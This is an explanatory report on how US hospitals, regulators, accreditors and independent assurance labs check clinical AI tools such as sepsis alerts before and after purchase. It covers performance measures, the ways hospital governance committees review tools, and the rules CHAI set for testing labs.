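# Hospital purchasing and assurance labs as oversight of clinical AI

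## How hospitals buy clinical AI and who can check it

Clinical AI is software that uses a statistical or machine-learned model to inform or document patient care. Hospitals in the United States use it to estimate which inpatients are getting worse, identify high-risk patients who need follow-up after they go home, and suggest treatments. Much of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main record system. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from their EHR vendor, 52% used tools from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves.

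Many clinical AI tools reach patients without a federal safety review, which leaves hospitals as the main check on the vendors that sell or supply the tools. People disagree about whether hospitals, alone or with help from independent testing labs, can do this job better than government regulators. This question has mattered more since October 2026, when the federal health IT office finalised the repeal of a rule that made vendors disclose what their tools learned from and how well they performed.

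Sepsis alerts are a useful example to follow through the process because so many hospitals have them. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. The software uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in each patient's record to calculate a score, and it alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a chosen level.

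### From vendor to bedside

At each step on the way to the bedside, somebody could stop a faulty alert. Most of these checks are optional.

| Step | Checks that the law requires | Checks that are voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the alert is legally a medical device | Vendor's own tests; independent lab |
| Supply | None on whether the alert works | Certification of the record system by the federal health IT office (ONC) |
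| Purchase review | Federal civil-rights office, for discrimination only | Hospital; independent lab |
| Contract | Court, if one side sues over a broken term | Hospital's own demands |
| Switching on | Civil-rights office; state, where it has a relevant law | Hospital; accreditor |
| Updates and use | FDA, for devices; court, if an injured patient sues | Vendor; hospital |

Epic Systems, which makes the most widely studied sepsis alert, also sells record systems and had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) trace the alert's history in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients. In 2022, Epic released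 a second version, which uses a different type of model that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. During development, the vendor decides which data the model learns from, which inputs it uses and what counts as sepsis. The vendor can also hold back a model that does badly in the vendor's own tests.

FDA can stop an alert before sale only if the alert is a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors, and it must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single lab result. It must also support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation so that they don't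 have to rely mainly on the software. A warning that a patient is allergic to a drug can meet all four conditions. In FDA's view, a sepsis alert does not, because it gives a specific output about a life-threatening condition and the clinician has little time to examine the reasoning behind it.

That guidance sets out the agency's thinking and is not itself binding. FDA said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device, yet MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were using sepsis tools without FDA review when the agency authorised its first one. FDA (2024) authorised that tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, in April of that year. A ward may therefore be using an alert that has not had a legally required check.

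Hospitals get alerts in one of two ways. Some alerts come with the record system, so the hospital already has a contract with the vendor and the data already flow. Others come from a separate company that connects them to the record, which leaves the hospital with more to do. Bayesian Health, a New York company, sells its sepsis alert this way. At MemorialCare, one of its customers, staff built the technical connection while the company and clinicians redesigned how wards respond to a warning (MedCity News, *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026).

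ONC, the health IT office of the US health department, influences this step by certifying record systems. To earn certification, a vendor must show that its system can perform functions such as storing patient and clinical information, letting doctors enter orders, and exchanging data with other systems. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the programme voluntary, but in practice hospitals have little choice. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays less to hospitals that fail to meet the terms of its interoperability programmes, which depend on certified records. More than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, according to Ouellette's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. But certification has never shown that a sepsis alert works, because ONC set no level of performance that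 a predictive tool had to reach. Even the duty to disclose ends on 28 December 2026.

**Purchase review** covers everything the hospital checks before it signs a contract or switches the alert on. In many health systems, a governance committee decides whether to approve, restrict or withdraw AI tools. It usually includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers and data specialists. The committee gets its authority from hospital management, and no federal rule requires a hospital to have one. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 66% named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department heads, and 74% named more than one party. These figures are self-reported, and a party accountable for evaluating a tool may not have the power to refuse it.

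A thorough review can take a lot of work. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital health system in Massachusetts. Epic set the model's design and list of inputs. Hospital staff matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier patient visits. They then ran a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but clinicians could not see the scores. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, across nearly 200,000 visits, before the health system considered using it in care. Federal law required none of this. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools with no internal validation.

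An assurance lab is an independent body that tests vendors' models on data the vendors have not seen. Such a lab could do part of this work for many hospitals at once, but no law requires vendors to submit their models to one. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit, proposed a national network of these labs but dropped the plan in 2025.

The civil-rights office of the US health department enforces a rule against discrimination through decision-support tools. The rule requires hospitals that take federal money, which nearly all do, to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce such discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that for many tools inside the health record, this rule is now the only federal minimum standard. It covers only discrimination, so an alert that misses half the sepsis cases in every group of patients may not breach it.

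A hospital can use the purchase contract to make its requests binding. It can ask for test results, notice before the model changes, or the right to leave if performance falls. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to have the contract require the disclosures that ONC is dropping, and to demand them again with every update. A court can enforce such terms, but only those the hospital thought to ask for. Even when FDA has reviewed a device, that review does not make up for missing terms, since the agency's clearance letters state that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties.

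**Switching on.** The hospital now chooses the score that triggers a warning, who receives it and what that person should do. The same product needs different settings at different hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Epic's second version gave scores from 0 to 100, and the threshold that picked up 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The committee can still refuse to switch the alert on, and so can the clinicians, who at MemorialCare had to approve the new way of working first.

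Outside bodies oversee clinical AI less directly. Accreditors such as the Joint Commission inspect hospitals, not software. Accreditation is voluntary, but most hospitals seek it because Medicare accepts it as evidence that they meet its conditions. States license hospitals and clinicians and can pass their own AI laws, so requirements vary by state.

Hospitals do not automatically switch to a better version of a clinical AI tool when one is released. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them were running the second version of its tool, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Yet Wong and colleagues found the second version better on every measure at all four health systems they studied. Continuing to use the old version is also a decision, and nobody outside the hospital has to approve it.

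The vendor of an FDA-cleared device must review and document design changes, ask for a new clearance if a change is large enough, and report certain injuries and malfunctions. Bayesian Health also drew up a plan to track its alert's performance after sale and investigate any decline. Tools that never went through FDA have often had no comparable safeguards. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* observed that no formal system tracked the safety of Epic's first sepsis model across hospitals and that nobody had to report harm to a central body. If anyone monitors such a tool, it is the hospital. Courts get involved only after a patient has been hurt and has sued.

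### How to tell whether an alert works

All of these checkers need a way to measure the alert, and four measures recur in the evidence. The results for Bayesian Health's alert, which FDA (2026) published when it cleared the product on 30 April, illustrate three of them. The study covered 7,732 stays at four hospitals. Doctors and a screening program determined afterwards which patients had sepsis.

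| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert flagged the patient | 185 | 784 |
| Alert did not flag the patient | 48 | 6,715 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 |

For a stay with sepsis, a flag counted only if it came within 24 hours of the onset.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags (185 of 233, or 79%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (6,715 of 7,499, or about 90%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. Counted by hospital stay, it is 19% (185 of the 969 in the top row). But one patient can set off several flags. Counted by flag, it is 12%, because only 221 of the study's 1,895 flags came at the right time in a patient with sepsis. Buyers therefore need to know whether the vendor counted stays or flags.

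Even a good model can produce a figure this low when the condition is rare. Only 3% of the stays involved sepsis, so even a small error rate among the other 97% produces more false alarms than true ones. If the same alert had the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, about 46% of the patients it flagged would have it. Positive predictive value depends on both the alert and how common sepsis is on the ward, which is one reason a result from one hospital may mislead another.

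The fourth measure is the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. The AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the trigger, which makes it convenient for comparing models but easy to read too much into. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the staff had used to train it. But at one plausible trigger setting, the model flagged 82% of the stays with sepsis, and 89% of the stays it flagged were false alarms.

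The Bayesian Health study also had a target fixed in advance, which required the plausible ranges for both sensitivity and specificity to lie wholly above 80%. Specificity met the target, but sensitivity did not, with a range from 74% to 85%. FDA still cleared the alert on the evidence as a whole, because it judged the performance equivalent to that of Sepsis ImmunoScore after allowing for differences in the patients on whom each tool runs. That may well have been a sensible judgement, but it means clearance doesn't guarantee that a tool met its preset target, so hospitals have to read the figures.

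### What it means to discipline a vendor

An overseer can be busy without having much effect on what vendors sell. It disciplines them to the extent that it does four things:

- It finds faults that matter to patients.
- A fault it finds costs the vendor a sale or forces a change to the product.
- The benefit reaches hospitals that did no checking of their own.
- It is independent of the seller.

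The silent trial at Mass General Brigham does well on the first of these, since it measured the alert on the patients it would be used for. Other hospitals benefit only because the staff chose to publish, and a poor result might not have lost Epic any business, because the hospital would still have needed Epic's record system. FDA's strengths and weaknesses look almost the reverse. It can keep a device off the whole market, so a refusal protects hospitals that could never have run a trial. But it judged Bayesian Health's product on the company's own study, from four hospitals, and it can refuse only products submitted to it. Whether hospitals do better than regulators can therefore differ on each count, and a hospital that finds more faults than FDA does may still protect far fewer patients.

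## The case for hospitals as the main check

People who want hospitals to do most of the checking point to what a hospital knows about its own wards. A vendor can show FDA how a sepsis alert performed at four hospitals. At a fifth, nurses may record vital signs less often, more of the patients may have cancer, and one doctor may cover several wards at night. These differences affect how many cases the alert catches and whether anybody can respond to it, and the hospital already knows about them or can find out. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance for hospitals published by Joint Commission and CHAI in September 2025, uses this reasoning. It treats local monitoring as critical because companies often build AI tools outside the organisations that use them and external review is inconsistent. It also warns that fitting a new tool into established ways of working can cause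 errors, even if FDA has reviewed it.

A hospital can also act in ways that a regulator can't. It can decline to buy an alert without proving that the alert is unsafe, and it can switch one off the same day because its own IT staff control what appears on clinicians' screens. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients there and the model began to raise spurious alerts. The hospital only had to decide that the model was no longer helping its own patients, whereas a regulator would have had to ask whether the product was unsafe across the country.

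Hospital review can also cover more software than FDA review, because a hospital committee can examine a tool whether or not it is legally a medical device, including one that the hospital's own staff built. The Joint Commission and CHAI would have the committee oversee scheduling, clinical documentation and billing software as well as tools that support a diagnosis. The hospital is also accountable for the care it gives. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, which sets out a review process for AI tools used in heart care, holds the institution responsible for authorising and overseeing a tool locally, even if the vendor supplies documents and updates.

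Supporters of this position can point to a few health systems with thorough programmes for checking clinical AI, and to accreditation as a way of spreading the practice to other hospitals. Their argument doesn't require every hospital to be doing this already.

### How a committee reviews a tool

Programmes differ in their forms and job titles, but the stages are much alike. Suppose a company offers a hospital a new sepsis alert.

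The review begins with an intake form. A clinician or manager who wants the alert states what problem it would solve, which patients it would cover, what staff would do when it fires and who would be responsible for it. The form also adds the alert to the hospital's inventory of AI tools, so that the committee knows the alert exists. Keeping the inventory complete is getting harder. Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, says that health systems are acquiring AI products at a breakneck pace (Digital Health Insights, *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026). Some tools will have been in use before the committee existed. UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin, gives those a shortened review, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

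Next the committee assigns a risk tier, which determines how much checking the tool gets. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A sepsis alert belongs in the top tier, because a missed case can be fatal and frequent false alarms take nurses away from other patients. Software that fills gaps in a clinic's schedule can get a lighter check.

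The committee then asks the vendor for evidence. Under the same guidance, hospitals should ask how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Many of the answers can be found in a model card, a short standard document on what a model is for, what data it was trained on, how it performed and where it fails. Sometimes the answers are enough to end the review. For example, if the company developed its alert mainly on young, healthy patients, a hospital with an elderly population has good reason to expect more errors.

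If the evidence is promising, the hospital tests the tool on its own patients or records, a step called local validation. Analysts usually start with past records, where they know who developed sepsis, and work out how many cases the alert would have caught at different trigger scores. The hospital may then run a silent trial on live patients, as Mass General Brigham did.

The second test matters because past records can make a model look more accurate than it is. A record may list a blood result under the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory reported it an hour later. A model tested on that record would use a result that was not yet available on the ward. Stanford Health Care, in California, ran 12 models silently in its live record system, each predicting the result of a laboratory test when a clinician clicked a button. *DEPLOYR*, the paper describing this work, recommends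 silent trials because performance measured live differed from the estimates based on past records.

A fairness check repeats the measurements for separate groups of patients, because an overall figure can hide differences between them. An alert that catches 80% of sepsis cases overall could catch only 60% in a group that accounts for a fifth of the cases and 85% in everyone else.

The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of US health organisations, places fairness checks throughout the life of a tool, which it divides into eight decision points, from choosing a problem to updating or withdrawing the software. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* lists 34 procedures across these points for a new tool and 37 for an existing one. Under this approach, buying a tool takes slightly more checking than building one, because the hospital has to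 establish that a ready-made tool suits the setting where it will run.

Approval should come with conditions. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the committee specify the following before a tool goes live:

- the intended use, the eligible patients and any prohibited uses
- the data that the tool depends on
- a named clinical owner
- what staff will measure, and how often they will review the results
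- how staff report incidents
- what happens when the vendor makes a material update.

For the sepsis alert, the committee might approve use on adult wards, prohibit use in maternity, and require a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. The hospital should also keep its own record of the version it is running, so that it does not depend on the vendor to report changes.

Monitoring means measuring the alert again at intervals after it goes live. A committee can decide in advance which results will trigger a reassessment, such as a rise in false alarms, a clinically important missed case or worse performance in one group of patients. New monitoring equipment or a change in the hospital's patients can also make the original test outdated. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an unusually complete form of monitoring. The team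 tracked clinicians' feedback, technical faults, output quality and cost. When it found a problem, engineers changed the software, and the team ran a controlled experiment to test whether the change worked.

The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to report safety events involving AI to an independent body, which could then warn others. Reporting would be voluntary, and the body would not reveal which hospital had reported. These warnings are one of the few parts of the process that could protect patients at hospitals that do no checking themselves.

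Finally, a hospital may replace a tool, restrict it or take it out of use. The reason for removal matters for interpreting a programme's results. UW Health uses "retirement" only for a tool it no longer needs, and puts removal for errors or poor performance in a separate category.

### What health systems have reported

UW Health's programme is one of the few with published counts of its decisions. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, it had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The applications included predicting severe sepsis, screening for fall risk in the emergency department, and forecasting crowding there to help set staffing. UW Health does not count removal for poor performance as retirement, so only the decision not to deploy could have been a refusal.

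Duke Health, in North Carolina, works on a larger scale. Its oversight programme for clinical algorithms covered 52 models when Duke described it in print, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases that each model passes through, with checkpoints between them. Developers first test the model on past data, and a silent evaluation on live data follows. In the third phase, a limited group of clinicians uses the model while staff measure whether it helps. The fourth phase is general use. The programme shows that a well-resourced health system can apply the same process to dozens of models, although the total does not show how many models the checkpoints stopped.

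Stanford's programme focuses more on whether a tool would be useful. Its reviews are called FURM assessments, after "fair, useful and reliable models". Callahan and colleagues (2024) described six of them in *Standing on FURM Ground*. Each combined an ethical review, a simulation of the tool's usefulness, a financial projection, a check that the IT department could run the tool, and a plan for monitoring. By publication, two of the six tools had moved to planning and implementation.

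The simulation uses the kind of local knowledge that the case for hospital review depends on. Suppose an alert flags 40 patients a day and the response team can see 10. The other 30 will get no extra attention however accurate the alert is, and the hospital might do better to raise the trigger score or hire another nurse. An outside tester who had only the model and a set of records would miss this shortfall.

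These reviews can be slow. At Mass General Brigham, the silent trial alone took six months. Purchasing can add to the delay. In England, networks of public hospitals buying AI tools for chest scans and X-rays expected to agree contracts by November 2023. Three networks that researchers followed closely signed in March, May and September 2024, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The tools were in clinical use at 24 of the 66 hospital trusts involved by November 2024, and at 43 by June 2025. Much of that time went on contracts and preparation, not safety checks. Still, hospitals can switch off a tool much faster than they can decide whether to use it.

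Duke, Stanford and Mass General Brigham are also large academic centres with data scientists on staff, so their results are weak evidence of what a typical hospital does. There is little published evidence from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found 19 proposed frameworks for governing AI in health systems, but only six of the documents it reviewed came from primary research. Most of the literature describes how a committee should work and includes little data on what committees have decided.

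### Do committees ever refuse?

A sceptic could conclude from UW Health's figures that committees approve nearly everything. Committees do have reasons to favour approval. Their members work for executives who may already have promised savings from AI, and the clinician who proposed the tool is often a respected colleague. If an alert comes from the company that supplies the hospital's record system, refusing it can look like obstructing a relationship the hospital has no intention of ending. Committees also hear complaints at once if they block a useful tool, but may never find out that a tool they approved is mediocre.

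Defenders reply that a count of refusals misses most of a committee's effect. A manager who learns that the committee will demand local test results may drop a weak proposal before submitting it. Committees approve other tools with a higher trigger score or for a narrower group of patients, and the record shows only an approval. Stanford's figures also look different from UW Health's, with four of Stanford's six tools not yet in planning or implementation when the results came out. Regulators also approve tools with imperfect results. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's alert even though it missed its preset sensitivity target.

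This reply is reasonable but hard to test. Withdrawn proposals leave no public record, and Stanford's four remaining tools may have been waiting for money or staff. Hospitals could provide better evidence by publishing which tools they approved, what they changed before approving them, and which tools they rejected.

Hospitals could also make it harder for a committee to give in to pressure to approve a tool. They could set the pass mark before the silent trial starts, because a team without one will be tempted, after six months of work, to decide that whatever result it got is good enough. They could also make someone other than the tool's sponsor responsible for the evaluation. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend regular reports to the hospital's governing board on AI use and its outcomes, which would at least let people outside the project see a run of easy approvals.

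### Accrediting the hospital instead of the product

If good governance depends on a few committed health systems, most patients will not benefit from it. One response is to inspect the organisations that use AI. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, argued for regulating health organisations as well as products. Several private US bodies now offer such oversight on a voluntary basis.

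The Joint Commission has the widest reach, since it evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with CHAI to write guidance and develop a certificate, and the two organisations expected to reach over 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission (2025)). The guidance followed on 17 September, as CHAI (2025) announced. It has seven elements:

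1. policies and governance structures
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. staff training.

The Joint Commission and CHAI state that the guidance is not meant to validate the effectiveness of AI tools.

The certificate, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, launched in early June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is voluntary, that applicants don't need to hold the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, and that it does not certify individual products. Days earlier CHAI had released a set of playbooks that show hospitals how to meet the requirements. One of their eight topics is the management of outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases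 AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission intends the certificate to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems, its leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in late July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Klein described the inspection to Digital Health Insights as "exactly the same as a hospital survey". The surveyor picked a tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it, the steps they had taken to introduce it and how they had rated its risk. The contract was long and heavily negotiated, and was with one of the system's biggest corporate partners.

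The surveyor then questioned people who were supposed to be using the tool. An emergency nurse said staff treat its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count. How staff use a tool matters because even one that performs well in tests can do harm if they follow it without thinking, or be useless if they ignore it.

But nobody in this process tests the model. The surveyor can see that an evaluation exists and ask how the hospital acted on it. A hospital should have trouble passing if it has no evaluation or uses a tool that nobody on the ward has heard of, but it might well pass if it carefully documented that an alert performed poorly and decided to keep it.

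URAC, an accreditor with a long history in pharmacy and telehealth, launched a similar scheme in September 2025, with one track for organisations that develop AI and another for those that use it. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that it looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". URAC promotes the accreditation on its website as a way for hospitals to ensure that AI tools are safe and effective, but states in a disclaimer on the same page that accreditation does not certify the safety or effectiveness of an AI system. A hospital that does not read the disclaimer could easily assume that an accredited vendor's product has been tested.

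The first three accreditations came in August 2026, and URAC had awarded eight by 4 September. None of the eight holders is a hospital; they work in areas such as specialty pharmacy, virtual mental health care and independent medical review. Accreditation led one of them, the AI consulting firm RediMinds, to write formal rules on employees' use of unapproved AI tools and restrict what they could enter into public chatbots, according to Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*. These rules usefully improve how the company is run, but they do not show whether any of its models is accurate.

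A third, more specialised scheme is the accreditation programme that the American College of Radiology launched in December 2026 for how radiology facilities choose, introduce and monitor AI. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that ten sites will pilot it in 2027.

Because accreditation is voluntary, the hospitals most likely to apply are those that already have AI governance in place. Hackensack Meridian had a formal governance structure long before the surveyor arrived. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, since organisations rarely seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators are reluctant to require something that few organisations have. Governments have solved this problem before by making accreditation mandatory. Health plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance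 exchanges, for example, must be accredited by a recognised body. More than 20 states have approached URAC about its AI programme, some to ask about writing it into legislation. If they did, hospital governance would become partly a form of regulation, with a private organisation inspecting hospitals on the state's behalf.

### Does accreditation improve care?

The AI certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they help patients. Ordinary hospital accreditation has a much longer record, but the evidence that it helps them is fairly weak.

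*Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) used about 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals to compare privately accredited hospitals with those inspected by state agencies instead. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, against 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Readmission rates for these conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4% against 23.2%. Death rates after six common types of surgery were the same in both groups. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those that used other accreditors.

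These results are evidence against the idea that hospitals approved by a private accreditor are much safer. The comparison hospitals were inspected too, so the results do not show that inspection is useless. With AI, the alternative to certification is often no outside inspection, so the benefit of certification could be larger. The study was also observational, and accredited hospitals may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

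*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett et al., 2017) compared patients admitted to nearly 2,000 hospitals during surprise Joint Commission visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03% for the survey weeks and 7.21% for the others. The gap was wider in major teaching hospitals, at 5.93% against 6.41%. Hospitals apparently did something better during the visits and stopped afterward.

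For AI, this suggests that occasional visits are a poor substitute for continuous measurement, particularly if the hospital knows when they are coming. The Joint Commission gives 30 days' notice of reviews for its related certificate in the responsible use of health data, which is long enough for a hospital to update its inventory and find missing evaluation reports. An accreditor could track how a sepsis alert performs during the rest of the year by requiring the hospital to submit monitoring results every few months, including the number of cases missed and the share of alerts that were correct.

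## The case for independent testing laboratories

Many community hospitals and rural clinics have no staff who could run a silent trial, and the accreditors that inspect hospitals do not test models. Supporters of assurance labs want the labs to test products for these hospitals and report the results to prospective buyers.

### One test for many buyers

The idea gained wide attention in December 2023, when the medical journal JAMA published online a proposal from leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024) called for a public-private partnership to set up labs across the United States. They pointed out that there was plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no national body to apply it. Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations for reporting a model's performance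 or describing its data, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Studies also used different criteria, so a hospital comparing two sepsis alerts often could not tell from the published results which was better.

Shared data would help most with small groups of patients. Suppose a hospital treats 300 patients with sepsis a year, and 15 of them belong to one ethnic group. If an alert catches 12 of the 15, its sensitivity in that group appears to be 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, they would have 150 cases, and the plausible range around the same 80% would narrow to about 73% to 86%.

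Common methods would make results comparable. One vendor might count correct alerts by hospital stay and another by flag, but a lab would count them the same way for every product.

Testing a product once for everybody would also save a lot of work. If each of the 95 organisations running the second version of Epic's sepsis model had repeated Mass General Brigham's silent trial, they would have run 95 trials of one product. The argument is weaker for that model than for a product that is the same everywhere, because local tuning leaves hospitals running somewhat different versions of the model.

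The proposal also included a public national registry of tested tools. A hospital that had done no checking could look up a product before buying it. A vendor with a poor report could lose sales across the country, a wider effect than a single committee's refusal would have. Labs could also cover software that FDA does not review and help vendors fix faults before a product reached more patients.

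John Halamka, one of the proposal's co-authors, runs Mayo Clinic Platform, the data and technology arm of the Mayo Clinic. Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, list five jobs for the network:

- measuring a model's performance and looking for bias
- measuring performance in subgroups of patients
- studying how usable the model is in practice
- simulating the consequences of using it, given a hospital's policies and staffing
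- monitoring it after it goes into use.

A lab can measure accuracy, overall and by group, using only stored records. Its other jobs require clinicians, details of how a ward works, or a live connection to a hospital. Halamka and Cerrato accept that a network that ignored local needs would approve algorithms that then failed to meet them. But they also argue that small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every hospital ran its own lab, and they see ethical problems with labs run by large AI developers. The JAMA proposal suggested starting with a few labs that try different approaches.

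### How a lab tests a model

The nearest thing to a working CHAI lab opened in late May 2025. The software company BeeKeeperAI joined with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta to test models for chronic heart failure. The medical schools had to keep patient records private, and developers do not want outsiders to see how their models work. BeeKeeperAI's product, EscrowAI, lets a model run on patient records without revealing the records to the developer or the model's workings to the school.

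CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* and Hill (2025), in *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*, set out the procedure:

1. The medical schools prepare a large data set on patients with heart failure, including clinical, demographic and social information.
2. The developer and a school agree on a document that describes the model, the data it needs, the outputs to report and any conflicts of interest. The developer specifies the data.
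3. The school selects records that match the specification and attests that they do.
4. The developer sends the model to the school's own computing environment.
5. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a computer that other programs on the machine cannot read. The records never leave the school's control, and BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the records or the model.
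6. EscrowAI logs which version of the model ran on which version of the data, and produces a performance report that nobody can alter afterwards.
7. The developer uses the results to complete a model card, and decides whether to publish it.

BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said a simple test could take a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. The developer pays, and the price depends on what data are needed, for how long, and how complex the model is.

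This arrangement makes it hard for a developer to tune its model to the test data, but gives the developer considerable control over what that data includes. A company whose model does badly in people over 80 could, in principle, specify a data set with few of them, and a hospital would have to read the specification to notice.

The service also could not show how the model would perform on a hospital's own patients. CHAI's certified providers would not offer local validation, so a hospital that wanted it would have to arrange it separately. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) that users of AI need to "validate it in the situation in which it's being used". CHAI had always described labs as a complement to local validation. A lab can still save hospitals effort, since a model that fails on a large and varied group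 of patients is probably not worth testing locally.

A bigger problem was that the service had no models to test when it opened, and none lined up. Blum said many start-ups are less ready than they claim, and that another validation "could create waves" for those already selling a product. A company with paying customers has little to gain from a test it might fail, unless its customers insist on one.

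### CHAI's rules for labs

A buyer can trust a lab's report only if the lab is competent and does not favour the vendor. CHAI planned to certify labs on both counts. Its draft rules, announced in October 2024, used ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories (CHAI, 2024). Labs would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect data and intellectual property. Their test data would have to meet quality requirements drawn from FDA's draft guidance on real-world data (information collected in ordinary care). Labs would also use measures that CHAI's working groups had chosen.

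Labs would report their results on CHAI's model card. The draft card covered the developer's identity, the intended uses and patients, the types of model and data, performance, maintenance, known risks and biases, and relevant studies. CHAI meant it to help hospitals choose products and to help record-system vendors comply with ONC's disclosure rule. An executive from Oracle Health, which sells record systems, led the group that designed the card. Involving vendors probably made them more likely to use the card, but it gave them a say in what they would have to reveal.

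CHAI's plans for publishing results changed. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* promised that evaluation results would be public and that the certification standard would help keep labs free of commercial conflicts. Hill's handbook makes publication optional. It also requires the report to meet parameters that the developer has approved, and CHAI receives confidential results only if the customer agrees in writing. The customer is whoever hires the lab, which in the BeeKeeperAI arrangement is the developer. A developer could therefore keep a bad result from every hospital and from CHAI.

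The handbook includes some real protections. It prohibits labs and their partners from withholding adverse data, tying payment to a particular result or hiding partnerships between developers and data suppliers. An organisation that supplies data should not have exclusive control over the testing. A lab that breaks the conflict-of-interest policy gets a written warning the first time and comes off CHAI's list for three months the second time. After a third violation, it loses certification and can reapply in a year.

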